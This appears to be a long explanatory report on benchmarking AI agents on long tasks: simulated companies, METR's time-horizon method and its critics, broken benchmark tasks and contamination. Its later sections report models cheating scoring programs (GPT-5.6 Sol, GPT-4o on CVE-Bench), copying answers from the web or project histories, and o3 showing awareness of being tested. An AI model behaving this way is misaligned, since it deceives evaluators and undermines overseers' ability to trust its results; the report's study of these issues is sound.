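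About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the model accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. Missing the deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment. Nothing identifies these clients except the record of failed contracts, and the model sees only its last 20 turns. To remember a bad client for longer, it has to write the client's name in a notebook, which the harness shows the model on every turn.

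The score is the money left at the end. Each of the 12 models played three times, each time in a world built from a different random seed (a number that fixes the random details). Only three models averaged more than $1 million: Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4. They were also the only models that consistently made a profit, though two others made one on average. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

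Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the conventional planners, went bankrupt in two of its three runs. It never wrote in the notebook and never inspected a contract before accepting it. Its ability to produce a long valid plan from complete information evidently did not carry over to a setting where it had to discover the facts and remember them. Anyone tracking only formal planning would have greatly overestimated this model's ability to run a project.

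*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a more detailed company. The model has $1 million and 500 simulated days to sell software subscriptions to 26 groups of customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. Customers' tastes drift, competitors improve, and the effects of a decision may take weeks to appear. The score is the cash at the end, and the simulation stops if cash falls below zero. Explicit rules determine almost every outcome, partly to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench. In that benchmark, another language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

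| System | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63M | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31M | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40M | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37M | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08M | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Rule-based policy | $15.76M | not reported | 500 |

The other 11 models also finished their best runs with less than the $1 million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in every run.

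The test also measures foresight more directly by having the model forecast its cash four weeks ahead in each simulated week. Over the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller forecast errors than three of the weakest models. The forecasts are a useful addition to the final balance because they depend less on the company's later luck.

### Why a simple rule belongs in the comparison

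A profit of $12 million in a simulated market is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the market might be so easy that almost any company would grow. A rule-based policy, a short program with no language model, provides a minimum standard. If a model can't beat it, the model's reasoning has added nothing that a few fixed instructions couldn't provide.

He and colleagues use a greedy rule that takes the best-paid contract on offer, assigns everyone to it, and moves the clock forward. The rule doesn't account for a client's record, so it keeps falling into the traps. A model that learned which clients to avoid should do better.

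The rule in CEO-Bench is stronger and earned more than any model. It fixes prices and quotas, concentrates on a few customer groups, and adjusts only the company's computing capacity as use changes. But Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tried many settings of the rule and reported the best one, so it benefited from repeated attempts that the models didn't get. Its earnings show that much better results were possible, but a person new to the market might not have achieved them.

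The result also raises doubt about whether success on the test depends on adapting to a changing market, as its designers intended, since a policy with fixed prices did best. Finding a good strategy early and keeping to it may matter more. The designers estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. If so, a policy that adapts could still do far better, but they call the estimate loose.

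### How much the results vary

The CEO-Bench ranking uses each model's best run. This favors erratic models, because one lucky run in three is enough for a high rank. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy at around day 190. If those count as zero, its average is $3.8 million, a third of its headline figure. Three runs are also too few to estimate reliability, since two bankruptcies in three runs are compatible with a true bankruptcy rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

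All the CEO-Bench runs used the same random seed, so they show how much a model's results vary within one market, but not how it would do in another. YC-Bench used three seeds, which covers more situations, but its results mix differences between markets with differences in the model's own behaviour. Separating the two would require several runs on each of several seeds, which is expensive because YC-Bench runs with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $86 each.

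Results also vary with the harness. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on CEO-Bench in their developers' own coding harnesses, where they took far fewer turns per simulated day. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu suspect that those harnesses' instructions suit software work. On YC-Bench, GPT-5.4 Mini's average result more than doubled when it could see 30 past turns instead of 20, but the larger GPT-5.4 did worse with the longer history.

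Shortening the simulation doesn't isolate planning either. When CEO-Bench lasted only 50 days, every model tested still finished with less than it started with. CEO-Bench concludes that models are weak even at short-term goals, but 50 days may be too short for a new company's spending to pay off. Running the rule-based policy over the same 50 days would help settle this.

### Partial credit

A final balance shows that a run went badly but not where. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each of their tasks into parts and scored every part from 0 to 1. There are 46 tasks, which models carry out by typing commands, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing faulty data-processing software. The score for a task is a weighted average,

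R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where r is the score on a part and w is its weight. Suppose a tester marked the September close this way. The model enters all the bills (1), matches the bank statement (1), finds half of the unbilled costs (0.5) and gets the profit wrong (0). If the profit has a weight of 2 and the other parts have a weight of 1, then R = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. A single pass or fail would give the model zero.

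Li and colleagues count a task as passed if R is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks, at 28.3%, and the average over 17 models was 6.4%. Requiring a perfect score lowers these figures to 19.6% and 3.2%, and ten of the models then pass no tasks.

Partial credit shows differences between these models. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 achieved almost nothing. The other 491 fell in between, including 90 that scored at least 0.75. Kimi K2.6 passed no task but scored at least 0.75 on five. Li and colleagues suggest that near misses could become more common before pass rates rise, which would make them an earlier signal of progress. This is plausible, but if the last few checks on a task are much harder than the rest, a model could stay at 0.9 for a long time.

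The paper also breaks down how 660 failed runs ended. (Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, so there should be 732 failures, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Of the 660, 518 were still working when they reached the 90-minute time limit. Most of these were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 124 runs, the model stopped by itself, and 14 of these runs scored at least 0.75. Seven different models stopped early on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left.

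The early stops are good evidence of poor self-checking, but the timeouts are harder to interpret. A model may have planned its time badly, repeated work it had already done, or been running on slow servers. The time limit may also not have applied equally, since one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per task. Giving every model three hours on the same tasks would show how many of these failures are due to speed.

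None of these papers on simulated companies and terminal work tested GPT-6 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much between July and September 2026 that people tracking progress should not treat these papers' results as the current limit.

### Diagnosing a failed run

*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, organises research on long tasks partly by the stages of the work, which gives testers a list of places to look for failures. Planning is deciding what to do, memory supplies the information for that decision, and execution is carrying it out and recovering from errors. A plan can fail because the model committed to it before learning enough, and memory can fail because a summary left out a detail that mattered later. The survey doesn't treat self-checking as a separate stage, but the early stops above are a good reason to add it.

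One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's YC-Bench runs shows how the diagnosis works. At turn 7, the model wrote two rules in its notebook: to accept a contract only if the work divided by the staff's hourly output was less than the hours left before the deadline, and to do one contract at a time. At turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven active contracts over the whole run and had 16 at one point.

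Both rules were good. Suppose each of the four contracts needs 800 units of work, the staff produce 40 units an hour, and each deadline is 60 working hours after acceptance. If each contract is accepted only after the previous one is finished, each takes 800 / 40 = 20 hours and all four succeed. If all four are accepted together and the staff divide their time equally among them, each contract gets 10 units an hour and takes 80 hours, so all four miss the deadline.

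| Stage | What happened | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model worked out a correct rule at turn 7 | Not the first failure |
| Memory | The notebook was in view at turn 8, but the model later failed to record which clients were traps | Not the first failure, but it caused losses later |
| Execution | The model accepted four contracts at once | The first failure |
| Self-checking | The model didn't compare its actions with its rules, and its notes still showed $152,000 when the balance was −$3,000 | Allowed the error to continue |

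The run's failures fit this account. Of its 17 failed contracts, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them, another 18% went to employees who were poor at that kind of work, and 12% came from clients that had already caused trouble. He et al. describe the pattern as a gap between reasoning and execution.

The diagnosis is less certain because the harness's instructions told the model to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible." At turn 8 the model may have been following that instruction instead of forgetting its rule. A tester could check by replaying the first seven turns, then deleting the instruction in one set of runs and, in another, making the harness refuse a second contract while the first is unfinished. The replay is possible because the simulated world has no randomness once it has started. If deleting the instruction is enough to make the model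 keep its rule, the problem was a conflict between instructions. If only the refusal works, the model has trouble acting on its own plan. Each version needs several runs because the model's answers still vary.

In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type on 104 everyday office and household tasks. Their system scored 77.1% without planning help or a final check. Adding a stage that divided each task into smaller ones raised the score to 80.4%, as did adding a final check and repair instead. With both, the system scored 82.1%, less than the 83.7% expected from summing the separate gains, so the two probably fix some of the same failures. They couldn't measure memory's contribution this way because, without memory, the system lost track of its work or ran out of room for text and couldn't finish the tasks.

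## Measuring the length of task a system can complete

The planning tests above score models in dollars, contracts and valid plans, which makes their results hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures all tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

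The 110-minute figure describes how hard the task is, not how long o3 could work alone. The model may finish much sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a trend

METR's procedure has six steps.

1. It collects tasks that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and in the original suite they took people between one second and 16 hours.
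2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
3. It runs the model in a harness, six times per task. (In the original suite it was about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.
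4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
5. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
6. It plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope gives the doubling time.

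To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. If the furniture maker has 200 bills to enter at five minutes each, the work takes nearly 17 hours, but METR would call it a five-minute task done 200 times, because 200 people could split it between them. Finding out why the ledger and the bank statement disagree is a longer task if each correction reveals another problem.

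### Recovering the curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Let t be the length of a task and h the 50% horizon. The predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the same relation the other way round, as the length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

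At 50% the bracket equals 1, so t = h. At 80% it equals 1/4.

In METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

1/β = ln(27/289) / ln(1/4) ≈ 1.71

β ≈ 0.58

This curve is shallow. The model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% only when tasks are more than ten times as long.

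### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data. He supposed that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h:

p(t) = (1/2)^(t / h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h. Errors compound here as they did in the section on reasoning, but over minutes instead of steps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 289 ≈ 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR reported.

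| Task length | METR's curve | Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

So Claude Opus 4.5 fails short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, and long tasks less often.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a language model. Suppose a language model faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, and Ord's model is exactly right for each. Its half-life is one hour on one kind and 20 hours on the other. Across both kinds, the 50% horizon is about 194 minutes and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio is 0.21, instead of 0.32 for each kind alone, because the language model fails some short tasks of the harder kind and still completes some long tasks of the easier kind.

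METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon in the original suite, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at one task would all succeed less than 2% of the time.

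The measurement may account for some of the gap. Errors in the human times weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. The 27 minutes is also an estimate from METR's curve, which may have the wrong shape there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly harder for AI systems. If longer tasks in that range are no harder, a slight change in success rate could move the 80% horizon far below 27 minutes.

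A model's 50% horizon alone is a poor basis for calculating its reliability on short tasks. For example, Ord's formula would have greatly overestimated Claude Opus 4.5's reliability on half-hour tasks.

### The series so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of tasks. The figures below come from that version, some from before METR corrected an error in March 2026 and some from after.

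| Model | Date | 50% horizon | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | After |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | After |

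(The last date is when METR evaluated the model. The others are release dates.)

The error was a penalty term in METR's curve-fitting program. Such terms are commonly used to stop a fit from following noise, but this one kept the program from finding the curve that best matched the results. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR found that the difference arose because recent models solve most of the suite, which leaves few failures from which to estimate where the curve should fall.

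Together, the new suite and the correction gave GPT-5 three different horizons, although the model had not changed. Its horizon was 137 minutes in the original suite and 214 minutes in the new one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published a month after the correction, put it at about three hours. Comparing GPT-5's horizon in the original suite with Claude Opus 4.5's in the new one would suggest that the horizon had grown by a factor of 2.3 in under four months. Using the new suite for both models gives a factor of 1.5.

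METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has slightly more than tripled since Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months before Astra, though the two figures come from different task suites.

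### Three doubling times from one set of data

METR's January 2026 data give three quite different growth rates, depending on where the line starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A straight line fitted to the whole period averages slow early growth with faster recent growth. Starting the fit later gives more weight to recent progress but leaves fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR changed its task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

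Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. He concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and o1, the leading models' horizons rose through most of that easier range, so the growth in 2023 and 2024 may overstate how much the models improved. The growth since then is harder to dismiss.

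METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it nears a fixed date. METR hasn't fitted a curve that levels off because it sees no sign of slowing, and data from before a slowdown can't be used to predict where the curve would level off.

Faisal puts the doubling time in the November update at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the 89-day and 131-day figures. Because the tasks have changed, this isn't evidence of a slowdown since January. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should give the starting year and the version of the suite.

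### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's original tasks were all in software or research engineering. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for similar trends in other areas, including driving and operating ordinary computer programs. Many other benchmarks publish only an overall score, with no human time for each task, so METR used a method that needs less detailed data. METR warns that much of this data is weaker than its own.

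METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with very different horizons at any one time. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about seven minutes in work where it is two orders of magnitude behind. The furniture maker can therefore infer little from a model's long horizon in programming about how much bookkeeping it can do, though that horizon may be a reason to expect fast improvement.

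The UK's AI Security Institute applies the same idea to cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newest models were above the earlier trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. METR's trend is less likely to be an accident of its task suite because a government body also found rapid growth using different tasks. But cyber tasks, like METR's, are technical and easy to score, so the agreement doesn't show that the trend holds for other kinds of work.

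### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR estimates its 50% point at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of about 11 months of progress even at the fastest of the three rates above. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

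The long tasks are also less well measured than the short ones. A METR researcher explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long the very long tasks take people.

METR accepts this objection. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and it can't show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

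Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. If three people each spend a week on one task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and some of those people may fail. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, says that collecting human times for the existing suite has already taken several researcher-years, and the set is incomplete. The writer expects the cost to grow exponentially with task length, and the results to become less valid because most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. For example, a programmer who works on something for a month will usually have to ask colleagues questions, which isn't possible in a sealed test environment.

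### Who was timed

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circle. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It says they probably take longer than an expert would at work, because they don't know the project beforehand. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

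Using only successful times biases the estimate in the other direction. In the example of the four-hour task, suppose a third person gave up after ten hours. METR's average would still be four hours, but counting the failure as at least ten hours would raise it to at least 5.4 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such problems affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

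The doubling time holds up because it depends on ratios. If every human time is too short by the same factor c, every horizon is too, and

log(c × h) = log(c) + log(h)

so the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives one possibility, that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and couldn't test it without more data from METR. If that happened, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, recent models' true horizons are longer than reported, and the real doubling time is shorter.

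Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason not to take "12 hours" literally, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons have been growing exponentially.

### Tidy tasks and judgment

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing mostly on METR's own paper. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out much open-ended work. The tasks involve no other people or agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change during the job, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

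Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real open-source software. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. METR says that most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, in reply to people who think its chart predicts the end of office work.

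In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what was missing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers marked the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation designs, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Press accounts differ, however, since Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. Ratings like these can't easily be turned into a horizon, because a design that took a person a week may be worthless, and two researchers may disagree about whether it is. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard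 to establish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. An agent with a 50% time horizon of a week would be expected to complete far more tasks of that length.

### Why 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low and arbitrary bar, since unreliability has been the main weakness of these models. He points out that even a model that had nearly exhausted METR's task suite at 50% had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

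The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the required success rate. With h = 289 minutes and 1/β = 1.71, the 90% horizon is 289 × (1/9)^1.71 minutes, or just under seven minutes. The 99% horizon is 289 × (1/99)^1.71 minutes, or about seven seconds.

That last number is unreliable, which is why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is difficult to time people accurately on very short tasks. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in 50 has a broken scoring program, a perfect model scores 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other.

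That reply is reasonable for someone who wants to know how fast models are improving, but it doesn't help the furniture maker decide whether to let a model work on the ledger unsupervised. The 80% horizon is a better guide for that decision, though even at that task length the model fails one job in five.

### One model, three horizons

METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most extreme case of a horizon depending on how testers score the runs. In some runs the model cheated, getting the scoring program to accept its work without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

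The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 89 days, that difference equals more than 13 months of progress.

The shallowness of the curve explains why the scoring matters so much. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success on a task of length t:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If a change in scoring doubles the odds of success at every task length, which would raise a 50% success rate to 67%, then h rises by a factor of 2^(1/β). With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, that factor is 2^1.71, or about 3.3. To multiply the horizon by 24, the odds have to rise by a factor of about 6.4, which would raise a 50% success rate to 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol's slope may be different, but for any model with a curve this shallow, a moderate disagreement about which runs to count leads to a very large difference in the estimated horizon.

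METR considered none of the three values robust, and the two higher ones are well above 16 hours, the point at which it considers its suite unreliable. A tracker who needs an entry for this model should record all three values with their scoring rules, because choosing one means deciding whether a model that gets round a task without doing it as intended has shown the ability to do it.

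## Checking that a score reflects the capability

METR got three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs by scoring cheating in three ways. Most published scores are a single figure with few details about the test, so a tracker has to consider what besides the capability could have produced the score. It makes sense to check the tasks first, because no later check can make a result valid if the tasks are faulty.

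### Are the tasks sound?

SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, has 500 problems. For each one, the model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check that the model's change fixes the fault without breaking anything else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

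The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a detail missing from the description. For example, one set of tests requires a function named "get_annotation", but the description never gives that name, so a model that repairs the fault with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work that wasn't in the description.

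The 59.4% applies only to problems that gave o3 trouble. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slow progress may have been due more to the tasks than to the models.

Choosing problems this way can't reveal the opposite fault, a test so weak that bad repairs pass it, because o3 would have passed those problems consistently. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs, which suggests that weak tests are common too.

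OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 of the flagged tasks as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken therefore refers to the full public set, though reviewers closely examined only the flagged tasks.

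The post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit, which covered the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The two audits are compatible, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak. Without those, its figures fall to between 23% and 25%.

Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nearly a quarter of the tasks had no fair solution, a model could hardly score above 77% by solving tasks fairly. A higher score suggests that the model had memorized or found some of the answers.

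Task faults are fairly easy to fix once someone looks for them. A tester can read a random sample of both passes and failures, remove the faulty tasks and rescore every model, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Reading only the failures would bias the corrected scores upwards.

### Has the model seen the answers?

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

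GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model recalled in its chain of thought that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

Such probes can show that a model has seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to its score. If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the score is unaffected, since a model may benefit from material it can't recite. Testers therefore also use tasks the model is unlikely to have seen.

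| Type of task | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (written after the model's training) | Memory of the task | Answers that the model finds during the test |
| Private | Copies of the task in training data | Loopholes in the scoring, and faults that outsiders can't inspect |
| Altered (new names or numbers) | Memory of the exact answer | Memory of the method |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, documented the first two gaps in late 2025 by searching the logs of its own tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, it found that GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. CAISI points out that this can happen even when a task is newer than the model.

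CAISI also used a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw. One task required GPT-4o to use the flaw to put a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data, and the scoring program accepted the result. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks.

Copying may have been much more common on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026) describes second-hand an experiment by Cursor, which makes coding software, in which Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's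 score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

These numbers also show that looking up an answer doesn't prove a model needed it. The lookups account for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14. If the whole loss came from those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without looking up the answers.

Altering a task may also make it harder, and a lower score could then wrongly suggest that the model had relied on memorized answers. A conventional planner served as a control for the disguised planning problems, and it did equally well with either set of names. A tester who renames the menus in the furniture maker's accounting package could ask a few bookkeepers to try both versions.

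### Did the model get a fair chance?

Blocking internet access can make a score too low. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that models could install software that the tasks required. A model without that software might fail for reasons unrelated to its programming ability. Evaluators can avoid this problem by providing the required software and blocking all other internet access.

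Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. The same model can score very differently depending on the conditions:

| What changed | Model and test | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per task, from $1 to $50 | Claude Fable 5, APEX-Accounting | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Permission to run code | Claude Opus 4.8, hidden formula with 127 known terms | 3% | 98% |
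| Counting a task as solved after any success in eight attempts | Claude Fable 5, APEX-Accounting | 9.5% | 20.1% |
| Several agents instead of one | Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 83.7% | 86.6% |

The last row comes from the system card (a document that a developer publishes about a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The changes in the first two rows, like the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, are larger than most differences between competing models.

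A tracker can check whether a budget was high enough by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, it partly reflects the limit and not only the model's capability. Even then, a forecast of office work should use a budget that matches what customers would spend, since the furniture maker won't pay $50 to have one bill entered. A test of what the model can do at all needs a much higher budget.

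Refusals need to be counted separately from failures. Suppose a model could solve 80% of a set of cybersecurity tasks but refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty. Its score is 0.75 × 80% = 60%. If the next version refuses nothing, the score rises by 20 points without any gain in skill. A tester can report how many tasks the model refused and its success rate on the rest, but if the model refuses mostly hard tasks, that rate will overstate its skill. Testing a version with fewer safeguards would avoid the problem, but usually only the developer or a partner can do this.

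### Does the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hold back, or look for the answer key.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, follows up a 2025 study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as intended. During one stage of training, the share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work became more common on both kinds of test.

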